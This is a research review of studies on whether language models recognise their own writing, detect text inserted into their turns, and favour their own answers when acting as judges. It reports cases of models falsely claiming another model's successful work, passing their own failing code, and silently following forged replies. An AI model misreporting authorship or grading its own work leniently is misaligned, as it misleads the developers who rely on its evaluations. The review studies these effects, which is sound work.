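When a model reads its own text in a new conversation, it has no memory of having written it and can judge only from the wording. *AwarenessBench* (2026) calls this "amnesic authorship attribution". Some studies have found that models can recognize their own text this way, and others that they can't. St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how researchers presented the texts.

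### Conflicting early results

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary next to one by a person or another model and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from people's but not from other models'. All three models did worse when they saw one summary at a time, and GPT-4 then rarely said it had written a summary, even when it had. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate on pairs, so the summaries did contain usable clues.

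Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, adapted security questions to test whether models recognize their own answers. Ten models wrote questions meant to reveal which model had answered them. All ten answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. Some questions were useless for this, such as one asking how many times "e" appears in a sentence.

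Davidson and colleagues found that no model consistently recognized its own answers. The models roughly agreed on whose answers were best and claimed those as their own. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

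In a harder test, reported in *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read every text separately and chose its author from a list of all ten. About one answer in ten was right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Only four models ever named themselves as the author of a 500-word text, and five did so for the 100-word texts. For the 500-word texts, 97.7% of the answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of those texts.

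A model may fail to name itself for reasons unrelated to whether it recognizes its own text. The list gave exact product names, which a model may not know, and GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as unreal on the grounds that it had not been released. Some models were also reluctant to claim any text as their own. In a simpler test, where the model only had to say whether it had written the text, GPT-5 reasoned that claiming authorship without being certain "isn't a good idea".

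The accuracy figures from this simpler test are also hard to interpret. Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model could score 90% by always answering "no". The models averaged 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones, which Bai and colleagues count as failure. But a model that labels 90% of its own texts and 50% of the others as its own can tell the two groups apart fairly well, and its accuracy would be only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54%. If both groups counted equally, it would score 70%.

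### How the format changes the result

St. Amand and colleagues tested up to 21 models in four formats. The model saw either one text or a pair, in a user's message or in assistant turns. The texts were answers to 250 requests from four domains: summaries of how-to articles, open conversation, questions about safety-sensitive topics, and programming. For single texts, the researchers told the model that half were its own and weighted both halves equally, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

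Accuracy was highest when the two texts appeared as a pair in a user's message. In this format, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more in every domain, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B did worse than chance in several domains. A model can do consistently worse than chance on pairs only if it can distinguish the two texts, so Llama evidently could, but it often identified the wrong one as its own.

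Quality explains many of these mistakes. When the researchers showed models the same pairs and asked which text was better, the models that most often preferred their own text usually also recognised it most often. R², the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, was between 0.61 and 0.89 for pairs, depending on the domain, and between 0.04 and 0.75 for single texts.

This correlation could also arise if models preferred their own texts because they recognised them. To get an outside measure of quality, St. Amand and colleagues used each model's Elo score, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They then fitted a line:

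Accuracy = *α* + *β* × (reader's Elo score − other author's Elo score)

Here *α* is the expected accuracy when the two models have equal Elo scores, and *β* is the effect of a difference between them. For pairs in a user's message, *α* was 59.9% on average, and accuracy changed by 15 percentage points for every 100 points of Elo. A typical model would therefore be about 75% accurate against a model rated 100 points lower and 45% accurate against one rated 100 points higher.

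| Format | Accuracy at equal Elo scores | Change per 100 Elo points | Models clearly above chance at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, user's message | 59.9% | 15 points | 17 of 23 |
| Single text, user's message | 54.0% | 6 points | 19 of 23 |
| Pair, assistant turns | 59.8% | 9 points | 9 of 12 |
| Single text, assistant turn | 51.6% | 5 points | 8 of 12 |

(The counts treat a model with reasoning switched on as separate from the same model without it, and the scoring of single texts halves the size of any effect.)

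At equal quality scores, most models still did somewhat better than chance and a few did much better, so quality is not the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 was expected to identify its own text in 72% of equal-scoring pairs when they appeared in a user's message and 79% when they appeared in assistant turns. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 54% and 69%. But with a single text in an assistant turn, every model was within five percentage points of chance.

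Even the remaining accuracy may not come from recognising authorship. Two models with the same overall rating can differ in quality on a particular task, and St. Amand and colleagues did not control for the length or correctness of the answers.

Their results make the earlier disagreement less surprising. Panickssery and colleagues got their best results with pairs of texts, and two of the three sources they compared with GPT-4 were weaker models. Bai and colleagues used single texts and nine other models, some at least as strong as the model judging the texts.

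### What a model takes to be its own style

A difference in length can make self-recognition look better than it is. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat model Llama3-8b-Instruct could tell its own texts from people's, and usually from other models'. But its texts tended to be longer, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers cut all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own from people's, but lost most or all of its ability to tell them from other chat models'.

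The base version was also sensitive to the difference in length, but attributed the longer texts to someone else. The chat version had apparently learned its own writing style in post-training. When shown one text at a time, the chat version was right in 52.3% to 65.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the base version stayed at chance.

Perplexity does not explain the chat model's success. Its own texts were usually more predictable to it than people's texts were, but its answers hardly reflected this difference. In most comparisons, it would have done better by choosing the more predictable text. A model's internal states may contain information that its answers don't reflect. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a classifier trained on such states could separate models' summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short.

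Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for a "self" direction in the chat model. They took 290 pairs of texts that it had attributed correctly, one by the model and one by a person, and averaged the difference between its internal states just before it answered. They removed the parts associated with particular answer words, such as "yes" and "no". They then tested the direction in several ways:

- Adding it in the middle layers made the model claim every text, whoever had written it, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them.
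- Removing it reduced the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%.
- Adding it only while the model read one of two texts made the model more likely to pick that text as its own.
- Adding it during an unrelated yes-or-no task had no effect at the layer where it worked best.

The direction therefore affects claims of authorship rather than agreement in general. But it may represent something broader than the model itself, because the researchers derived it by comparing the model's text only with text written by people. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or very technical, which suggests that it marks text typical of a chat assistant.

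The base model's internal states also responded to its own texts along this direction, but the response predicted claims of authorship only in the chat model. Post-training seems to have linked a familiar style to the answer "me". The direction can't be the model's only clue, because removing it from the texts themselves made the model less confident in the right answer in only 53% to 58% of trials. About 50% would be expected if the removal had no effect.

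G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claimed a similarly broad range of text as its own. The probability that it claimed a summary was 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries, about as high for those by its base version, and near zero for those by people. But its predictions were more specific to the individual model than these claims suggest. When G. and Lindsey had several models all write and read as a pirate, each model's predictions still had lower entropy on its own text than on the other models' text.

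A model can also learn to treat another model's style as its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained Qwen 3.0 30B to identify GPT-OSS 120B's answers in open conversations as its own. After training, the rate at which it picked GPT-OSS's text as its own rose by 75 percentage points on summaries and 95 points on safety questions, but fell by 5 points on code. The model was evidently applying a learned rule about which style was its own, and it could apply a false rule as well as a true one. Such training can also change which answers a model prefers when acting as a judge.

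### Noticing text that someone else inserted

Lindsey's experiments suggest that a model can notice a prefill by comparing it with what it had intended to say. To measure how often models notice, Wang and colleagues tested eight models on everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings, so they knew its usual answer.

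They then inserted text that favoured one option into the model's reasoning, the opening of its answer or an earlier reply. They recorded whether the final answer went against the inserted text and whether the model, when asked, said that someone had inserted text into its turns.

Claude Opus 4.5 normally chose indie games. In one conversation, an earlier assistant reply favored blockbusters for their "wow factor". When the user asked for a final answer, the model gave its usual one, writing "Honestly? Indie games" and explaining why. It did not object that the earlier reply was not its own.

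Wang and colleagues measured detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of altered texts that a model identified and the share of unaltered texts that it accepted. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on altered reasoning. It never reported an unaltered text as altered, so it must have caught about 35% of the alterations. It caught only 9% of altered earlier replies.

Detecting the inserted text and returning to the usual answer were nearly uncorrelated across all models and conditions (*r* = 0.08). When the inserted text favoured the other option, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 48.6% of trials with altered reasoning, often without reporting the alteration. When the inserted text was the opening of an answer, it more often reported the text but still followed it.

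Whether Claude Opus 4.5 reported inserted text and whether it followed that text depended on different features of the text. When another model had reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds that Claude would report it were 4.7 times as high, but the rewording had little effect on whether Claude followed it. The odds that Claude's final answer would go against the text were 32 times as high when the text opposed its usual preference as when the text supported it.

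A model that reliably prefers indie games may choose them again whoever wrote the previous reply, so returning to its usual answer doesn't show that it recognised anything. Detection is better evidence, but it varied widely between models. Style was the main influence on detection in the three Claude models, while in Gemini 3 Flash it made no difference and the preference mattered more. The other four models almost never reported an insertion.

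Results also depend on the question researchers ask. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it reached 96% balanced accuracy at detecting altered reasoning that opposed its preference. But when it explained why it thought someone had altered its reasoning, it cited unusual structure in 97% of cases, mainly the presence of a visible reasoning section. If that structure caused its verdicts, much of its success came from knowing how its replies are normally laid out.

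In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed 14 models the same conversations, some with one assistant reply replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at telling replaced replies from original ones, with an AUROC of 0.80. Which model had written the replacement made little difference. The original conversations came from public datasets, so even the unaltered replies were not the tested models' own. The experiment therefore measured whether a model can detect a reply that doesn't fit the rest of the conversation. When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

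### Claiming successful work

The tendency to claim better text also appeared in longer records of agents fixing software. Wang and colleagues found that some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a record as their own if the fix had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful attempt by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrongly said the work was its own, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process."

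Claude Opus 4.6 did the opposite and labelled nearly everything as not its own, including most of its own successful work. A test that used only other models' records would have made it look very good at recognising text it had not written.

Results from one kind of record did not carry over to another. When asked the standard question, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on software records and 52.3% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41.0% and 74.0%. The records also differed in length, formatting and use of tools, any of which could reveal the author. The researchers' software had added hidden tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as its reason for rejecting a message.

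### What recognition can explain about consistency

A model's ability to recognise its own writing can't explain the results of experiments in which it never wrote the text. Tsui's inserted errors and Armstrong's "Yes" and "No" answers came from the experimenters. A model might still take such text for its own because it appears in the assistant's turn, which is plausible given how rarely Claude Opus 4.5 noticed altered earlier replies. If other models are similar, explicit detection probably hasn't spoiled many experiments with forged replies. But forged text can change a model's behaviour without the model reporting it.

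Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards work they had really produced, when it appeared in their own turn. Recognition is a more promising explanation for this, but St. Amand and colleagues found that recognition was weakest when models were shown a single text in an assistant turn, with no model expected to score more than 54.4% at equal strength. The two studies can't be compared directly because they used different tasks and mostly different models. If models are about as poor at recognising their own patches, the leniency probably depends on something they can't report, such as the lower entropy of their predictions. Li and colleagues likewise found that some models marked the assistant's turn internally but could not say that a message there was theirs.

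A model may also be more likely to claim a patch because it judges the patch to be good, so a correlation between high ratings and claims of authorship would not show that recognition raised the ratings. A better test would have a model rate patches that all fail the same checks and say which ones it wrote. If explicit recognition causes the leniency, the model should be lenient towards the patches it correctly claims, but not towards its own patches that it fails to recognise.

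A model may accept a text as its own and still disagree with it. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with questions about ethics and about the model's own values, such as whether it would seek power. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected inserted reasoning that opposed its usual answer 86.8% of the time, up from 48.7% on everyday choices, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. It sometimes described an inserted answer as its own mistake and then corrected it. In one case, it wrote that its "first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree" and reversed an earlier reply that said it was wrong to wake a niece for school.

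## Whether judges favour their own text, and what an authorship label does

Developers often have one language model grade answers from several models, which may include the grader itself. A judge that rates its own answers above equally good answers by others has a self-preference bias. The bias might come from the judge recognising its own text, which models can do only some of the time, or from favouring a familiar style. It might also be partly an artefact of how researchers measure it.

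A judge can pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or check an answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, called a rubric. When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect its choice. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two summaries in each pair, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Researchers therefore usually show each pair in both orders and combine the results.

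### When the judge is also the better writer

How often a judge picks its own answer is a poor measure of bias. Suppose a judge compares 100 of its answers with a rival's, and its own answer is better in 70 cases. It picks its own answer 80 times. A perfect judge would have done so 70 times, so better answers account for most of its lead.

Suppose also that the judge picked itself in 68 of the 70 cases where its answer was better, and in 12 of the 30 where it was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break the excess down as follows:

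Excess = (1 − *A*) × *H* − *A* × (1 − *L*)

*A* is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, here 0.7. *H* is how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse (12/30, or 0.4), and *L* is how often it picks its own answer when it is better (68/70, or 0.97). The excess is 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so a judge could have no excess and still give itself many undeserved votes. Later studies therefore focus on *H*.

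Even *H* does not establish favouritism, because the judge might have voted for the worse answer in those 30 cases whoever had written it. It may have been unable to tell which answer was better, or may have made the same mistake when judging as it made when writing.

### Two early explanations

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 preferred its own summaries with an average probability of 0.71 on one news dataset and 0.91 on another. The researchers had no human ratings to compare with these figures, but they pointed out that when two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, their probabilities of preferring their own added up to more than 1. The two models cannot both be right about the same pairs, so some of the preference must have been undeserved.

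When they fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries, recognition and self-preference rose or fell together. As a control, they fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary. These are the results for GPT-3.5 on the dataset used for its training:

| Training | Identified its own summary | Preferred its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Recognising its own summaries (500 articles) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
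| Picking the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Picking the more readable summary | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The controls fell on the same line as the other models, which the researchers took as evidence against a side effect of fine-tuning. But the results in the table could also arise if fine-tuning taught the model a rule for choosing between two summaries, which it then applied to any similar question. Counting vowels teaches a model nothing about authorship, yet after training on that task the model gave almost the same answers when asked which summary it had written and which it preferred. On the other dataset, a version trained to count vowels identified its own summary with probability 0.18 and preferred it with probability 0.17. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully establish that recognition causes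 the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, and defined the bias as:

*P*(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − *P*(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other model's. Its bias score, the difference between these rates, was 0.52, the highest of the eight models tested. Three weaker models had negative scores.

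This measure can find bias in an unbiased judge if the judge writes much better than its rivals and people sometimes vote for the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people vote for the worse answer 8% of the time. They will vote for the other model 122 times, 76 of them by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with only 46 of those votes, or 38%, but with over 99% of the votes for GPT-4. Its bias score would be about 0.62, higher than GPT-4's actual score. In this example people prefer GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, as they did in the real data.

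Wataoka and colleagues found evidence for familiarity in the other six judges. They grouped pairs of answers by how much their perplexity for the judge differed. Most judges favoured the answer that was more predictable to them, and four did so more strongly than people did. In most of them, the tendency was about equally strong whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own, so familiarity alone could explain the bias.

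The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they could not test this explanation on it. They also tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that these too depended on perplexity more than people did, but they had no human votes on the Llama models' own answers.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Researchers can measure quality without human votes in mathematics, factual questions and code. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven open models compare their own answers with those of seven fixed comparison models, and looked mainly at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

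Models that solved more problems were also better judges. They picked their own answers more often, but mostly when those answers were correct. When Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. On factual questions and code, the figure for the largest models was about 81% to 89%.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged pairs in which it was wrong and its rival was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on factual questions. This is compatible with the better overall results because the model seldom made a mistake that its rival avoided. On both kinds of question, stronger models were generally more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong.

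The high rate may reflect a repeated mistake. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it will probably misunderstand it again while judging, so its own answer will look right. Chen and colleagues found that having judges write out long reasoning before their verdict reduced the undeserved votes. The reasoning may have led judges to work out the problem again and find some of their mistakes, but it may also have reduced favouritism.

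Many judging tasks have no correct answer to check against. For these, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used three other models as outside judges to separate an answer's quality from the tested judge's preference for its own text. It found that an answer's style and the data used in a judge's post-training could both affect this bias. The outside judges are an imperfect standard because they may have biases of their own.

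### Another model's bad answer as a control

To test whether authorship matters, one can ask how a judge treats a bad answer that someone else wrote. Roytburg and colleagues added this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and Chen. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer from another model. For the same question, they found a third model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and measured:

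Δ = *P*(judge prefers its own bad answer to the reference) − *P*(judge prefers the third model's bad answer to the reference)

A judge that erred only because the question was hard would have a Δ near zero. In the example with 100 pairs, the judge picked its own worse answer 12 times out of 30. If it also picked a third model's worse answer 11 times, authorship would account for only one of the 12.

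Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured bias, and about half the tests lost their statistical significance. The average conceals large differences:

| Judge and task | Probability of preferring its own worse answer | Excess over a third model's worse answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 50 |
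| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |

Several judges still favoured their own text by about 20 points, while others showed no bias or a bias against it. On news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had first found self-preference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own worse summary than someone else's. The bias therefore varied widely between judges, even though only 10% was left on average. The largest models also provide the fewest cases, because they make fewer mistakes.

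Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to judges' uncertainty. They found that a judge was about as unsure when the bad answer was its own as when it was a third model's (a correlation of 0.85). But a judge could also share the third model's mistake and be equally confident in both answers. The control shows that the judge would have made most of these errors anyway, but not whether it was guessing or convinced.

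The bad answers may also have differed in how bad they were, since the researchers matched them only on losing to the reference. A strong model's wrong answer is probably more persuasive than a weak model's, which would look like self-preference in the strong model. When the researchers used only third-model answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, the results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise. A shared mistake is therefore unlikely to explain all of the remaining excess, but style and length still might.

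Long reasoning also looks less helpful with the control applied, since it reduced bias in some judges but increased it in others, particularly the Qwen models.

### Bias under yes-or-no criteria

A rubric leaves a judge less room for taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave twelve judges criteria that a program can check. One set came from instructions such as "no commas", and the other consisted of 5,685 software tests for 177 programming problems. The judges had to say whether an answer met each criterion. The measure is a ratio of wrongly awarded passes:

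Ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. On the instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On the software tests, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, so it passed very few failures by unrelated models, and a ratio of 20 can come from a fairly modest number of mistakes.

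Pombal and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5 failed only on difficult tests, where any judge would struggle. They grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained its failures. The ratio for gpt-oss-120b fell to 1.1 in the hardest group but stayed high in the easier ones.

This control measures how hard a program is for judges in general to assess, which may differ from how hard it is for the model that wrote it. If GPT-5 overlooks a bug while writing a program, it may well overlook the same bug when checking it, even if other judges find it easily. Programmers can miss bugs in their own code in the same way without favouring that code. Applying Roytburg and colleagues' control would mean having GPT-5 judge another model's program with the same bug.

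HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, had no program to settle the verdicts, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as their reference. Relative to that vote, and after allowing for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Seven of the twelve judges scored themselves too high and five scored themselves too low, which is more mixed than the clear pattern of self-favouring that the paper describes. Still, an extra 4.6 points could change the order of closely matched models. In the instruction tests, a majority vote of several judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

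The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they checked criteria or gave scores. It was more closely related to recognition and answer length than to perplexity. This is some evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, at least for newer models, although recognition and preference could both result from a judge's view of which text is better.

### Training a judge to recognise its text

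Changing how well a model recognises its own text and then testing it as a judge should give better evidence of cause than a correlation. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three models to identify their own text, then had them rank several models' answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a widely used test of how well models follow requests. After training on pairs of texts from ordinary conversations, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3.0 30B 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts had smaller effects. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training.

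Models trained to identify another model's text as their own also began to rank that model's answers higher. GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher after this training on Qwen's text, and Qwen ranked the answers of the larger GPT-OSS 120B 0.33 places higher after training on that model's text.

St. Amand and colleagues argue that such a shift would not occur if preference followed style alone. But training may have had the same side effect as in Panickssery and colleagues' controls, teaching the models to pick a particular style when they saw two texts, even when asked for the better one. The effect was largest when the training most resembled the judging task, as one would expect if this explanation were right. One could test this by training a model to pick out Qwen's text under the question "Which of these did Qwen write?" If its ranking of Qwen's text rose just as much,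 calling the text the model's own would have made no difference.

### Judging choices instead of prose

All these experiments used text that a model had written, so style and quality varied with the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the differences in style by giving ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a stylistic feature of a story. Each model picked the 20 it thought most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times without writing any of the stories.

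The 300 sets had no wording that could reveal the author, but the models made different choices. A simple classifier identified which model had made a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The same ten models then rated every set from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how closely its parts depended on each other, and whether it seemed likely to lead to a story worth telling.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score than other sets. The gap was 1.09 points for Kimi K2.6 and 0.86 for GPT-5.5, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own sets 0.90 points *lower*. But nearly every judge liked Kimi's sets, so Kimi had good reason to do so too. To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a statistical model:

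Score = *β*₀ + *β*(self) × [the set is the judge's own] + judge + selector + set

The last three terms allow for how strict each judge is, how good each model's selections are, and how good each set is. *β*(self) is the remaining advantage judges give themselves.

Across all ten judges, this advantage was 0.18 points. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. A judge that gives almost every set a 6 will also give a 6 to its own sets, and if other judges rate those sets poorly, the statistical model counts the difference as self-preference. Without these two judges, the advantage fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

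Individual judges can be biased even if the average bias is zero. When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges and allowed the self-advantage to differ between them, the average self-advantage was no longer significant, but the standard deviation across judges was 0.41 points. Some judges may therefore favour their own sets while others are biased against theirs, as the raw gaps also suggest.

The researchers regard the result as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But the experiment is a weak test of the perplexity account, because every set uses sentences from the same list in shuffled order, which removes most of the differences in wording that make one text more predictable than another. It shows that judges do not generally favour their own choices, but is weaker evidence about whether they favour their own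 prose.

### "Your own" against "another language model"

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs for each judge, matching one of its own sets with a set from another model that it had rated almost equally when neither was labelled. The judge then rated each set separately, sometimes introduced as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false.

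| Who made the set | Average score, labelled as the judge's own | Average score, labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points. The two rows are almost identical partly because the researchers had chosen sets with similar scores, but that choice did not guarantee that the label would have the same effect in both. Judges responded as strongly to a false label as to a true one, so they showed no sign of recognising which sets were their own.

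The effect was largest for how closely the parts depended on each other (0.57) and for originality (0.53), and smallest for coherence (0.29). The next table compares each judge's scores with and without labels.

| Judge | Change with "your own" | Change with "another language model" | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
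| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled "your own" than to sets labelled "another language model". Six raised their scores for the first label and lowered them for the second. Claude and DeepSeek reliably raised only the scores of sets labelled as their own, GPT-5.5 reliably lowered only those labelled as another model's, and Llama lowered both. On average across the ten judges, "your own" raised scores by about 0.15 points and "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap came from lower scores for work labelled as another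 model's.

That division is less certain than the gap itself. The labelled prompt also included a statement that someone had picked the sentences "as most useful" for a story, which the unlabelled prompt lacked, and this could have shifted the scores under both labels. The second label also identified the set both as someone else's and as a language model's. Chae and colleagues cite a finding by Marioriyad and colleagues that judges rank text labelled as an expert's above text labelled as an ordinary person's, and text labelled as a language model's below both. Testing a label such as "a person's selection" would show whether the judges were marking down other authors or language models.

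General coherence pressure does not predict the gap, because only the stated author changed, not the set. The label "your own" raised scores from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Grok 4.3, although they had rated their own sets below other models' when they did not know whose they were, by 0.90 and 0.67 points respectively. A judge might sensibly raise its score if it took the label to mean that it had chosen the set as most useful, since such a set would probably suit its standards. For these two judges, however, accurate information about their selections would have lowered the scores.

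### Research proposals and a score that fell

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with full texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them in a uniform style. The judges scored them from 1 to 10 on a form designed for human reviewers. The table gives the effect of the label "your own" compared with the label for another model.

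| Criterion | Effect of the label |
|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.24 |
| Excitement | +0.21 |
| Overall score | +0.20 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.12 |

Real authorship again had no significant effect. The judges rated the same proposal as more novel and exciting when it was labelled as their own, but less feasible. Simple favouritism would raise every score. The label may have made a proposal seem more ambitious, and ambitious projects are usually harder to carry out. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the drop in feasibility scores was small.

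The effect on the overall score was also smaller than for the story sets, at about 2% of the scale's range compared with 7%. A proposal gives a judge more to assess than a list of sentences, which may reduce the label's influence.

### Labels that name a model

Earlier label experiments used the names of models, so a judge might have been responding to a model's reputation. In one of these, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one dataset, the probability that GPT-4 preferred its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones. On the other, it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2 did not respond to the labels on either dataset.

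*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a model's reputation can affect how its text is judged. GPT-4o (labelled "ChatGPT"), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one short blog post for each of ten titles. The same three models then picked the best post for each title, seeing true labels, false labels or no labels.

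Without labels, each model picked its own post about half the time, compared with a third under an even split. With true labels, the rate at which Claude picked its own posts rose from 46.7% to 60%, while Gemini's rate fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. When the researchers swapped the two models' labels, Gemini picked its own posts 51.4% of the time and Claude picked its own only 18.5% of the time.

Saraf and colleagues write that in one set of false labels, judges consistently favoured posts they believed to be their own. Their figures do not support this. In that condition, Gemini favoured posts labelled "Claude", and Claude favoured posts labelled "ChatGPT", which Claude had in fact written. The results fit better with a general liking for the name "Claude" and a dislike of the name "Gemini", which Gemini shared. The study used only 30 posts, so this pattern may not hold for other texts. Still,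 a judge that marks down text carrying its own name is not simply favouring itself. Chae and colleagues avoided the influence of names by leaving them out.

Choices between posts shifted by up to 50 percentage points, while scores for individual qualities moved by at most 12. A small change in how a judge values two posts can reverse its choice without altering either score much, so the results of the two methods are hard to compare directly.

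### Why the label had little effect on code

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written some insecure code hardly changed how risky the model rated that code. The study of story sets used a different scale, which may be why its result seems to contradict this one. The table converts each difference to a share of its scale's full range.

| What the judges rated | Difference between labels | Scale | Share of the range |
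|---|---|---|---|
| Story sets (Chae and colleagues) | 0.43 | 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Research proposals, overall (Chae and colleagues) | 0.20 | 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Risk of insecure code (Khullar and colleagues) | Usually under 0.5 | 0 to 10 | Usually under 5% |

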